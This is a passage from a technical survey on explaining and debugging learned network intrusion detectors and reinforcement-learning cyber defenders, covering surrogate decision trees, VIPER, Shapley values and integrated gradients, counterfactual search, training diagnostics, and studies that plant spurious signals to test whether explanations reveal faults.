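| nPrintML, CIC-IDS-2017 | F1 of 0.999 | 0.999 | Bits of the time-to-live field | Average F1 of 0.282 on campus traffic |
| Kitsune, Mirai recording | Anomaly scores up to 14 for attacks, 6.9 for harmless traffic | 0.99 | Packet counts | Attack scores fell to the harmless range at lower packet rates |

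The neural network in the first row separates virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic. It reads the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, but its tree uses only bytes 43, 47 and 49. All the non-VPN recordings include an Ethernet header and about 90% of the VPN recordings do not, so the bytes that follow are in different positions. In most VPN samples, byte 49 is a protocol number, either 6 or 17. In the other samples, it is part of a network card's address and is usually larger. The tree's first split, on whether byte 49 is at most 17, therefore separates two recording formats.

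To check this, Jacobs and colleagues changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to look like those of non-VPN samples. By the tree's logic, the network should then have misjudged every VPN sample, but its F1 did not change at all. The missing header shifts many bytes, so the network had plenty of others to rely on. Altering bytes 32 to 63 lowered F1 to 0.856, and only after they altered the first 128 bytes did the network do about as badly as guessing. The tree was right that the network relied on the start of the recording but wrong about how, despite its perfect fidelity. (Random bytes also produce packets that no real network would carry, which may explain part of the fall.)

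In a Heartbleed attack, a client sends a short message, claims that it is much longer, and receives part of the server's memory in the reply. The test set contained three such flows and 680,000 from denial-of-service attacks, so Jacobs and colleagues balanced the training data by copying the rare flows. The full tree had 899 nodes. They pruned it to three branches, and the first tested whether the server's largest packet exceeded about 12,000 bytes, which was true only of Heartbleed. When they removed that feature, the total waiting time between the server's packets worked almost as well, because the attacker had never closed the connection between messages.

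They then launched 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed each connection after the leak. The random forest detected none of them, so it had learned a peculiarity of one recording. This result also contradicts the tree. The replies in the new attacks were about as large as before, so the tree's first test would presumably still have caught them. The forest must have relied on something else, probably the timing. An oversized reply is a real sign of Heartbleed, so a developer who trusted the tree might have approved the detector.

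nPrintML treats every header bit of a flow's first five packets as a separate feature, 4,480 in all. Its tree relied on the time-to-live field, a counter that each router lowers by one. The starting value depends on the operating system, and was 64 on the machine behind most of the attacks and 128 on the one behind the distributed denial-of-service attacks. The attacks also came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside. Jacobs and colleagues removed this field and other prominent ones step by step, retraining each time. With only the optional part of the TCP header left, F1 was still 0.990.

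They tested the original model on 12 hours of traffic from their university's campus, using alerts from Suricata, another intrusion detection system, as labels. The model found none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows and about 14% of the 1,366 port scans. The tree helps to explain the missed scans. Most scans in the training data consisted of a single packet, so the model had learned to identify scans by the absence of a second packet, but most scanners on the campus network sent a second packet. Suricata's alerts are not ground truth, so the exact figures are uncertain, but labeling errors are unlikely to explain a fall this large.

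Kitsune's tree relied on the volume of traffic, which fits the earlier finding by Arp and colleagues that a simple packet count detects the same attack. But when Kumar and Thing ran Trustee on Kitsune, they got a tree of 133,377 nodes with a fidelity of only 0.786. Pruning it to ten branches lowered the fidelity to 0.721. The results may differ because Jacobs and colleagues used equal numbers of harmless and attack packets, while Kumar and Thing sampled the original recording, where attack packets outnumber harmless ones by more than five to one.

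Trustee did much worse on three later detectors. On the same recording, the unpruned tree for HorusEye had a fidelity of −1.365 and the one for HELAD scored 0. ENIDrift's unpruned tree scored 0.715, but pruning reduced it to a single node, which always gives the same answer, and its fidelity fell to 0. Low fidelity is at least a clear warning not to draw conclusions about the detector from the features its tree uses.

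### Why a policy needs more than a high match rate

A network defender's decisions change what it observes next, whereas a traffic classifier's decisions do not change the next flow. Suppose a developer records a defender at work and fits a tree to its actions. The tree then runs on its own and leaves an intruder on a server that the defender would have cleared. The next observation shows a deeper break-in than the defender ever allowed, so the recordings contain no example of how to respond. The tree will probably err again, which leads to observations even less like the ones it was fitted to.

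The standard remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. It runs the tree, records the action the original policy would have taken in each state the tree reached, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger for this reason to build the tree its explanations are based on.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, kept this loop but treated some disagreements as more serious than others. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses *V(s)*, the return that the original policy can expect from state *s* onwards, and *Q(s,a)*, the expected return if it takes action *a* once and then continues as usual. If the tree chooses action $\hat{\pi}(s)$, that choice reduces the expected return by $V(s) - Q(s,\hat{\pi}(s))$. They prove that the expected sum of these reductions, over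 the states the tree itself visits, equals the difference in return between the policy and the tree.

The weights have to be set before the new tree exists, so VIPER assumes the worst action in each state:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

It then resamples the training examples with probabilities proportional to these weights, fits a tree to the sample and repeats the loop. At the end, it keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

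A made-up defender with two states and two actions shows the effect. In 99 of an episode's 100 steps, there is no alert and the policy does nothing, since a needless Restore would lose 1 point. In the remaining step, an intruder is about to encrypt a server. Restoring the server loses 1 point, while doing nothing loses 200. Neither action changes the rest of the episode.

| State | Policy's action | Worst action | *w(s)* | Share of examples before weighting | Share after weighting |
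|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | Do nothing (0) | Restore (−1) | 1 | 99% | 33% |
| Encryption about to start | Restore (−1) | Do nothing (−200) | 199 | 1% | 67% |

A tree can match more of the policy's decisions than another tree and still be a worse defender. One that always does nothing matches 99% of the decisions and loses 199 points per episode, while one that always restores matches only 1% and loses 99 points, though neither is a good defender. After weighting, the encryption state makes up two thirds of the examples, so a tree that gets it wrong no longer looks accurate. Bastani and colleagues prove a similar mismatch between match rate and performance in an artificial environment, where a policy that copies the original in every state but one earns nothing and a policy that contradicts it almost everywhere earns nearly the maximum.

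The weighting also makes trees smaller, because the tree uses fewer splits on states where the choice of action matters little. In the video game Pong, with the game state given as a few numbers instead of the screen image, VIPER reached a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967.

Errors in the values carry over into the weights. If a simulator ignores break-ins that end within a step, the states where they happen will get little weight. VIPER may also hide a habit that a developer is looking for. In a state where no action affects the return, the weight is zero, so VIPER would leave that state out of the tree's training data. The unnecessary web searches that Yang and colleagues planted, for example, did not lower the reward as long as the answer stayed correct. A developer looking for shortcuts should therefore measure plain fidelity as well, and a developer who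 wants to run the tree should measure its return.

### Explaining the model or replacing it

Jacobs and colleagues cite critics who consider explanations added after training unreliable and want developers to use models that people can read from the start. On this view, a surrogate tree explains only its own decisions, not those of the model it imitates. Jacobs and colleagues reply that the patterns in network traffic are increasingly too complex for models designed to be readable.

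The method's own case studies partly support its critics. The VPN and Heartbleed trees matched nearly all of the models' decisions on the original data but made wrong predictions on altered inputs. Underspecification affects the explanation too. When several features carry the same information, many rules fit the model's decisions, and the tree may not pick the one the model uses.

The trees were still useful because they narrowed hundreds or thousands of features down to a few that a person could look up, which led to experiments that exposed serious faults. But the evidence came from those experiments, which were run on the original models. A surrogate tree establishes little if nobody tests what it suggests, and a model may still have faults when its tree's splits all look sensible, as the Heartbleed case shows.

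A tree can also have a fault that the model lacks. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, in which the player only has to keep the ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree played perfectly in testing. They then used a program that checks logical formulas and found a starting position from which the tree would lose. When the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original neural network lacked this fault, although they could not rule out that it had others.

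They repaired the tree by adding one question at the top, and the program then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. If a developer runs the tree instead of the neural network, such a proof applies to the system in use, even if the tree doesn't resemble the network. Running the tree is the best answer to the critics, because it follows their advice and uses the network only to train the tree.

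The proof required exact equations for the ball and paddle, and no one has these for an office network with real attackers. However, some requirements concern only single decisions and can be checked without such equations. Suppose an audit requires that a defender never restore the operational server unless its observation shows root access. A program can check this by going through every branch of the tree, and even the 769-node tree for the original Pong has only 385 branches.

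Replacing the network with a tree can reduce performance. On a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. A tree of that size is too large for a person to read, though a program could still analyse it.

### What newer extraction methods improve

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025), which searches for small trees by logical reasoning, reports that another recent method clearly outperforms VIPER when the tree has to be small. A tree trained to imitate a network uses splits to reproduce whatever the network does, including behaviour that does not improve return. A tree optimised directly for return can leave out that behaviour, but for the same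 reason it is not evidence of how the network chooses actions.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) simplifies a tree after extraction. The method reruns the policy after each edit and keeps the edit only if it passes a non-inferiority test, which checks that the return has not fallen by more than an agreed margin. In the invented example, Trustee's pruning could delete the branch for the encryption state because it covers only 1% of steps. Rerunning the policy would reveal the loss of 199 points, but only if the rare attack occurs in the test episodes.

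When agents work as a team, as the defenders in CAGE 4 do, extracting a separate tree for each one ignores how they coordinate. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point and reports that a joint version of VIPER produced better and more robust policies. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) extends this approach, with examples such as the traffic lights at seven connected intersections.

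Other work aims to produce trees that a program can verify. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree has about 1,800 questions when the longest branch has 15, and about 4,200 when it has 20. To help human readers, the paper reports how often each feature appears in those questions. Distance to the nearest target, for example, accounts for 18% of them. These counts show which features the tree uses but not how they affect its decisions. The fitting also minimises the unweighted number of disagreements with the learned policy, so a tree with high fidelity could still be wrong in the one state that matters.

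### Why a tree over named machines does not transfer

A decision tree normally tests a fixed list of columns, which does not suit a defender meant for networks of any size. Nyberg and colleagues had this problem with the tree they fitted to one of their agents. The agent's input includes each machine's type and its relations to other parts of the network, but not its name, so the agent cannot distinguish two office machines called ap01 and ap02 unless their relations or alerts differ. Its graph neural network applies the same calculation to every machine and passes information along the connections between them. But the tree's input was "fully grounded", meaning it referred to specific machines.

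Suppose the agent had learned to isolate any machine that has an alert and connects to another machine with an alert. This rule fits in one sentence, but a tree over named machines needs a separate version of it for every pair. The test network had 37 machines, so the tree could need up to 1,332 versions, counting each pair in both directions.

The tree would also learn only the versions that occur in its data. If no recorded attack reached ap07, the tree would have no branch for it, and a reader might conclude that the agent ignores that machine. If most attacks passed through ap03, the tree might split on ap03 first. This would look like a memorised shortcut, a fault the agent cannot have because it never sees names.

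Changes to the network are also a problem for a decision tree. Nyberg and colleagues randomly left out some of three machines before each episode, and this had no significant effect on any agent's return. They also deleted a machine from the agent's input once the agent had shut it down. If a tree had a column for each of those machines, the column would be empty whenever its machine was missing, and a new machine would have no column.

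Naming specific machines in the tree is less of a problem when the policy itself depends on them. The learned defenders that Wolk and colleagues tested, for example, depended on which server was which, so a tree over named hosts could represent their policies accurately, including their failure to transfer.

For policies that do transfer, Nyberg and colleagues suggest inductive logic programming, which learns rules about any machine that meets a condition, but they did not try it. A simpler option is to give the tree columns that don't refer to specific machines, such as the number of neighbours with alerts or, as in the 2026 verification trees, the distance to the nearest target. But the developer has to choose these columns in advance, and the agent may use a pattern that none of them describes. The tree would then approximate that pattern with the columns it has, and its fidelity could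 still be high on familiar networks. Developers should therefore measure fidelity on networks not used to build the tree.

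## Tracing decisions to inputs and following how they were learned

A surrogate tree summarises a whole policy, so it can easily be wrong about a single decision. A developer can instead examine one decision in the original policy, such as a defender restoring a healthy server, by using attribution to score how much each input contributed. There are several ways to calculate the score, and they can disagree completely about the same input.

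### Removal, gradients and Shapley values

Removal is the simplest method. The developer replaces one input with a neutral value, runs the policy again and records how far the decision score, such as the probability of choosing Restore, falls. The choice of neutral value matters. In the second CAGE challenge, setting a host's access bits to zero indicates that the host has no intruder, rather than hiding the host from the agent.

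A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one input changes very slightly. It is quick to calculate for all inputs at once, but the developer needs access to the network's internals. It also describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the observation, so an input whose effect has levelled off gets a gradient of zero. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as an observation without any alerts, to the actual observation:

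$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here *F* is the decision score, *x* the observation and *x′* the baseline.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a policy, it adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each input changes the score when it arrives:

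$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all inputs, *S* is a set that leaves out input *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when only the inputs in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* arrive before *i*. The values of all inputs add up to the difference between the score with every input and the score with none. An exact calculation needs the score for every subset, and a 52-bit observation has far too many subsets for that, so the usual software, SHAP, estimates the values.

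Suppose two monitoring tools both report a break-in on a server. Either report alone raises the score for Restore from 0 to 0.7, and so do both together. If the developer removes one report, the score stays at 0.7, so that report gets a removal score of 0. The same is true of the other. For the Shapley value there are two orders, and whichever report arrives first adds everything:

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7 - 0.7) = 0.35$$

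Gradients depend on how the network behaves for input values between 0 and 1. If the score is $0.7(x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)$, the gradient for each report is 0 when both are present, but integrated gradients give each report 0.35.

An auditor can conclude from the removal score of 0 that losing one report would not have changed this decision, which is useful to know if one of the tools is unreliable. The auditor cannot conclude that the policy ignores the report, because the report alone can produce the whole score. The Shapley value of 0.35 indicates that the report affects the score in at least some combinations. But no single test would show an effect of 0.35, because adding the report changes the score by either 0.7 or nothing.

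Two quite different policies would also give each report a Shapley value of 0.35:

| Rule the policy follows | Score with one report | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either report is enough | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Each report adds half | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Both reports are necessary | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

The difference matters if one of the reports is an artefact of the scripted attacker. Under the first rule, the artefact alone can trigger a Restore, so the defender will raise false alarms on other networks. Under the third rule, the defender will miss every real attacker who doesn't produce the artefact. To find out which fault the policy has, the developer should run it with only the artefact present and then with only the real sign.

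### Two early studies of network defenders

Researchers tried these methods on network-defense agents before 2025. Those agents are now outdated, but the difficulties in interpreting the results still apply.

In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied three defenders for the second CAGE challenge. The first defender received the standard 52 bits and an extra bit for its last action. The second received two numbers per host and the same extra bit, and the third received only the 52 bits. The researchers removed one type of input at a time: the attacker's access to each host, whether the attacker had scanned each host, and whether the defender's own last action had succeeded.

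| Defender (attacker) | Mean return with all inputs | Without access | Without scans | Without last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 bits (B-line) | −14.43 | Large fall | Small fall | −30.42 |
| 27 numbers (B-line) | −12.95 | Large fall | Largest fall | −40.6 |
| 52 bits (Meander) | −17.71 | −781.23 | −44.70 | Input not used |

In the removal test, access mattered most for two of the three defenders. Foley and colleagues were surprised that scans mattered most for the second defender. They also ran SHAP, which ranked access first and scans second for all three. They took this as support for the removal results, but the two rankings conflict for the second defender. The rankings can differ because SHAP measures effects on the agent's output, while the removal test measured the return over whole episodes. An input that matters only in the few steps before a server is compromised could have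 a low average attribution but a large effect on the return.

Foley and colleagues asked whether the agents were really defending the network or doing so as a side effect of some other objective. They concluded from the importance of the access inputs that the agents were aware of the need to remove attackers. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the defenders' returns depend on information about access. A defender that guards only the operational server, or one that restores hosts needlessly, would also need this information. Removing the access inputs for all hosts at once cannot distinguish these cases.

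The paper also does not state whether the agents were retrained after the removal. If they were not, the third defender was probably receiving reports that every host was clean. Its return of −781 is not far from the −972 that Wolk and colleagues measured for a defender that does nothing. Without retraining, the result would show how the defender reacts to false reports, but not how well a defender could learn to act without the reports.

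An agent's return can fall even when its effect on the network has not changed. This happened to H-MARL when Rice and colleagues switched off its check of the busy flag, which in effect removed one input. The same change lowered KEEP's return by 82 to 155 points across nine attackers other than the standard one, so an input's importance, measured this way, also depends on the attacker.

Foley and colleagues found and repaired one fault without using attribution. Their full defender has a controller that identifies the attacker and hands over to a specialist. An earlier learned controller never identified Meander in the first four steps. The researchers recorded the attackers' moves and noticed that only Meander scans two different hosts that early. A rule based on this identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test episodes. This rule and another new controller improved the return against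 Meander by 11.7%. But the rule is a shortcut, because it relies on how two scripted attackers behave. An attacker who scanned one host and then roamed the network would face a specialist for B-line, and the better of the two B-line specialists lost 270 points per episode against Meander.

The second study, *EIReLaND*, comes from the research institute SRI. Cheung, Claypoole and colleagues trained agents to allow or block each new internet address. The agent sees the address, which consists of four numbers from 0 to 255, and how much of the server's processor and memory is in use. In one experiment, attackers sent web requests designed to exhaust both. Harmless addresses began with 10.1, 20.5 or 130.105, while attackers' addresses had a second number of at least 150.

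Cheung and colleagues plotted the share of correct decisions against pairs of address numbers, and the agent's confidence against each number separately. When the second number was above about 160, the agent blocked every attacker with high confidence. Below that, its confidence fell and it made some mistakes. Integrated gradients also showed that the second number mattered most. For every malicious address, it received more attribution than all other inputs combined, while processor and memory use received almost none.

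The mistakes clustered at extreme values of the third and fourth numbers, although these had low attributions. This is probably because the agent blocks an address only when it estimates at least a 0.5 probability of an attack, so a small contribution can change the decision. For example, if the second number contributes 0.52 and the third and fourth together subtract 0.04, the total is 0.48 and the attacker gets in, even though the second number's contribution is 13 times as large. Attribution measures how much each input contributed to a score, but it doesn't show which input would have to change for the agent to act differently.

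Cheung and colleagues treated the low attribution for processor and memory use as confirmation that the agent relied on addresses. They could also have treated it as the discovery of a fault, because they had chosen which addresses would attack, whereas the load on the server is an actual effect of the attack. In another experiment, with a flood of connection requests that the attacker never completes, a surrogate tree needed only one rule, which was to allow an address if its second number is at most 127. This admits half of all possible addresses, and in this kind of flood the attacker can put any source address on its packets. The study did not aim to improve on existing defences, and it does not report retraining an agent to use a better signal.

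They generally found the plots and the tree more useful than attribution. Plots work well for an agent with six inputs, but nobody can plot 52 bits in the same way.

Several of the same researchers later worked on the study that found unnecessary Restores in two CAGE entries. Claypoole and colleagues also found in that study that about 56% of the winning entry's actions were Removes, but only 0.26% of its actions were Removes on a host where the attacker had user access. Fewer than one Remove in 200 could therefore have evicted an attacker. The agent mostly chose this unpenalized action when there was no break-in to respond to. Attribution would accurately explain these choices without showing that they had no effect, so a developer should first compare actions with the true state. This study also describes a pattern without showing that anyone corrected it.

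### The smallest change that alters an action

Attribution leaves open which changes to a situation would change the agent's action. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) addresses this by explaining a single action in two parts. The robustness region shows how far the situation can change while the action stays the same, and the minimal counterfactuals are the smallest changes that produce a different action. The method only requires running the policy on chosen inputs.

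The developer first describes each state by a list of variables, some numerical and some categorical. The distance between two states is

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in \text{numerical}} |x_j - x_j'| + \sum_{j \in \text{categorical}} \mathbb{1}[x_j \neq x_j']$$

The last term adds 1 for each category that differs. The search then works as follows:

1. Start from the state in question and run the policy on every state at distance 1.
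2. If the action is the same, add the state to the region and examine its neighbours in turn.
3. If the action differs, record the state as part of the boundary and go no further in that direction.
4. When no states are left to examine, report the region and the boundary states closest to the start.

One of their examples is a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, which has to collect a passenger at one of four landmarks and drive to another. When the taxi and the passenger are at the same landmark, the trained agent picks up the passenger. The region for this action contains only three states, which differ only in the destination. If the taxi moves one square or the passenger waits elsewhere, the agent drives instead. A developer would hope to see this, because a pickup should depend on where the taxi and passenger are, not on the destination.

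The size of the region is hard to interpret on its own. Before training, the agent responded to the same situation by driving into a wall, and the region for that action had nine states. In another situation, where the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger, a half-trained agent wrongly drove north, and its region had one state. The fully trained agent drove south, and its region had 125 states. A good decision can therefore have a small or a large region, so the developer has to check which changes leave the action the same.

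For a network defender, the method could expose a shortcut that nobody suspected. If the smallest change that stops a Restore is clearing an alert on an unrelated office machine, the developer has a specific fault to investigate. The method also works in the earlier case of two reports. If the agent restores whenever the score is above 0.5, removing either report alone does not change the action, but removing both does, so the pair appears as a counterfactual at distance 2. However, if a single unrelated change also alters the action, that change is closer, and the pair will not be among the minimal counterfactuals.

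The full search is practical only when the region is small. A shorter version stops at the smallest distance at which the action changes. In the second CAGE challenge, this is feasible if changing two or three bits is enough to change the action. Elashkin and Grumberg deliberately include states that the agent cannot reach, so a developer would have to filter out the impossible observations.

The distance also depends on arbitrary units. Extending a flow by one second is a change of 1 if the developer records seconds and 1,000 if the developer records milliseconds, so the choice of unit could alter which change counts as smallest. The method also assumes that the policy always takes the same action in the same state. A developer could meet this assumption by making KEEP always take its most probable action, but KEEP scores far worse in that mode, so the explanation would describe a different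 defender from the one in use.

So far the evidence comes from toy environments. In a second grid world, Elashkin and Grumberg found a state where the agent's decision to move forward had a region of only two states, and they called this brittle. They did not retrain the agent or show that the brittleness lowered its return.

### Watching preferences form during training

An explanation of a finished policy does not show when a bad habit began. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) record an agent's internal values while it learns. They studied attackers in CyberBattleSim, on networks of 12, 22, 100 and 500 machines.

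Goel and colleagues' main agent uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates *Q(s,a)*, the expected return of taking action *a* in state *s*. During training, they averaged these values for each action over the states the agent had visited, which shows when one action's average rises above the others. On the 22- and 100-machine networks, the agent learned to prefer cracking a password vault. On the largest network, it preferred probing for Windows machines, which they interpret as a strategy of exploring before attacking.

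That interpretation may be right, but a high Q-value doesn't show that an action is useful, because the estimate includes all the reward the agent expects afterwards. Goel and colleagues discount each later step by 5%. If the best action in a state is worth 100, an action that earns nothing and changes nothing is worth 95, because it only delays the best action by one step. Q-values can therefore show when the agent formed a preference, but not whether the preferred action contributes anything. Comparing actions within the same state would be more informative than comparing averages.

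Another source of information is the temporal-difference error, which measures how wrong the agent's estimate was:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* the next state and γ the discount factor, 0.95. If the agent expected 20, received 10 and reached a state worth 40, the error is 10 + 38 − 20 = 28. Prioritised experience replay stores past steps and trains more often on those with large errors. With the settings in the study, the agent would revisit this step about seven times as often as one with an error of 1. A list of the steps with the highest priority therefore shows which experiences most influence what the agent learns.

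Goel and colleagues tested how well this error reveals change by disabling the agent's preferred action partway through training on the 12-machine network. The average error rose about sevenfold, while the return dipped only slightly before the agent found another route. Because they knew what had changed, this is good evidence that the error can reveal a reorganisation that barely shows in the return. A developer who sees such a spike in ordinary training would still have to find its cause.

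They also found that prioritised replay, which many researchers use to speed up learning, made the agent worse on the 100- and 500-machine networks. The errors stayed high for longer, and Goel and colleagues conclude that the agent kept training on surprising but unimportant steps. Leaving out prioritised replay is the closest the study comes to a repair, but the reward curves alone showed which version was better. The errors add only a possible reason, and this evidence is weaker if the averages cover only the steps chosen for training, since prioritised replay chooses steps with large errors.

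### Progress or repeated connections

In their introduction, Goel and colleagues name a fault that the reward can hide. An attacker might keep making connections of little value, such as to a Git service (which stores program code), that raise its reward without advancing the attack. To separate this from real progress, a developer needs a measure of progress that doesn't depend on the reward. The framework includes one, the share of machines the attacker has compromised:

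$$C_t = \frac{\text{machines compromised by step } t}{\text{all machines in the network}}$$

However, Goel and colleagues use it only to divide attacks into an early phase, with less than half of the network compromised, and a late phase. They found higher rewards in the late phase on all four networks. They report no test of whether individual connections gained the attacker anything, so the study does not show that the framework can detect this fault. They formally define the reward as the total value of the compromised machines, so reconnecting to a machine the attacker already holds should earn nothing, and the fault can arise only if the simulator also rewards something else.

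Their results suggest that developers can't identify useless connections by name. On the 12-machine network, the Q-learning agent gave Git connections a negative value. In another experiment on the same network, a Git connection became the best action after the researchers disabled the agent's first choice. On the largest network, they describe Git connections as an important way to move between machines. A developer could find out which connections are useless by recording the reward each one earned and whether it gave the attacker a new machine or password.

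Repeated Git connections did appear in one failure. Goel and colleagues trained an agent on the 500-machine network with a different algorithm, PPO, and tracked its entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its choices over many actions and near zero when it almost always picks one. Entropy collapsed between episodes 19 and 25, while the return was still improving. The return then fell, and from episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, the agent's preferred action was a Git connection. The repetition coincided with a falling return, so it was not a case of inflated reward.

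Entropy signaled the problem earlier than the return did, so monitoring it could let a developer stop a failing training run sooner. But entropy also falls when an agent has learned a good policy, and Goel and colleagues list the same decline as a sign of successful convergence. They do not report how often a collapse like this one leads to failure. They also did not test whether increasing exploration at episode 19 would help the agent recover, so they diagnosed the failure without showing how to prevent it.

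### Browsing a finished training run

*CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) presents a simpler tool, a web interface for training and examining defenders in the second CAGE challenge. The interface records both sides' actions, the reward, the network's true state and the defender's view of it at every step. A developer can plot the return over the whole run, then pick any episode and see the order and frequency of the defender's actions. Comparing early and late episodes shows how the mix of actions changed, and a chart showing almost no actions but one would suggest a collapsed policy.

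A separate view shows two diagrams of the network for any step, one with the true state and one with what the defender perceived. Comparing them helps explain why a defender restored a healthy server. If the defender perceived an intruder there, the mistake probably came from the observation, but if it perceived a clean server, the developer should examine the policy. The diagrams do not show which part of the observation led to the action, so finding that out still requires changing the inputs.

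The action charts cover one episode at a time, which makes it harder to see rates over many episodes, such as the share of useless Removes in the winning CAGE entry. CybORGView works only after training has finished, so developers can't use it to stop a failing run early. Tholl and colleagues expect it to help developers diagnose problems quickly, but they report no tests with users and no faults found or fixed with it.

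## Whether explanations reveal faults nobody suspected

When a decision tree or an attribution for a real defender points to an odd input, the method may still have missed a worse fault elsewhere. Researchers remove this uncertainty by planting a fault. They train a model so that it is sure to rely on an artefact, give its explanations to people or a program, and check whether they find the artefact.

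Few experiments have tested whether explanations reveal unsuspected faults in learned agents. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier studies and found none that compared several explanation methods on the same set of planted faults. The most thorough experiment on unsuspected faults, from 2022, used image classifiers. Its models are outdated, but it tested integrated gradients, an explanation method that researchers have also applied to network defenders.

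### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to judge bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and recognise dog breeds. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children before puberty.

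To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes:

$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's choice for image *x*, *c* is the planted signal and *j* is the class it marked in training. They treated a model as faulty if this score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. The score is computed from counterfactual pairs, so it gives a ground truth that doesn't depend on the explanations under test.

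They tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Attribution**, by four methods. Besides plain gradients and integrated gradients, they used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, and Guided BackProp, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network.
- **Concept activation**, by a method called TCAV. The user collects examples of a concept, such as a hospital tag or the wrist, and TCAV measures how strongly the score for a class responds to it.
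- **Training point ranking**, which estimates which training images most influenced the model's result on a given image.

For attributions, they measured how similar two importance maps look, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The "known signal" measure compares the faulty model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal, so a high value is good. The "unknown signal" measure compares the faulty and sound models' maps of clean images. A high value is bad, because a developer who has only clean images would see nothing unusual. The "false alarm" measure compares the two models' maps of images that contain the signal. A high value is also bad, because the sound model appears to rely on a signal it does not use.

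| Hand X-rays | Tag, known | Tag, unknown | Tag, false alarm | Blur, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

All four methods could confirm the tag when the researchers knew where to look. Guided BackProp did so best, but it was also the most prone to false alarms. None of them confirmed the blur. (An appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same measure of the blur, so that result is less secure.)

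Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions do not reveal an unknown tag. Their results for Guided BackProp support this, but the other three methods produced maps for the faulty and sound models that were only weakly similar by the paper's own scale. A developer might still miss the fault, because developers usually have no sound model for comparison, and the maps of two sound models trained from different random starts might differ just as much.

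TCAV detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the faulty and sound models gave similar results. Training point ranking worked if the researchers started from an image containing the signal, because the most influential training images tended to contain it too. But the share of influential images from the correct class, a common sign of a healthy model, rose when the model was faulty, so a developer who relied on it would have trusted the faulty model more.

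### What 200 people made of the explanations

The same paper reports a study in which 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About a quarter were machine-learning researchers or practitioners. The experimenters warned half the groups about possible spurious signals, but not the others. The table shows the median ratings.

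| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only group to reject the faulty model was the one that received a warning and saw TCAV. Still, "ineffective" is slightly too strong for the unwarned groups, because SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered their median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 without lowering that of the sound one. The paper marks both results as statistically significant. A rating of 3 expresses doubt but would not stop a deployment. The medians are also coarse, since people who had a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model above the sound one.

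### Why confirming a fault is easier than suspecting it

Suppose a defender restores servers because of an alert on one office machine, as in the earlier example. If the developer explains a decision made while that alert was absent, the attribution probably won't point to it. If the alert was present, it may get a high score, but the developer may see nothing wrong because a defender is supposed to respond to alerts. The developer will recognise the fault only by asking why an alert on that machine should lead to a Restore elsewhere, and a developer who asks this already suspects the shortcut.

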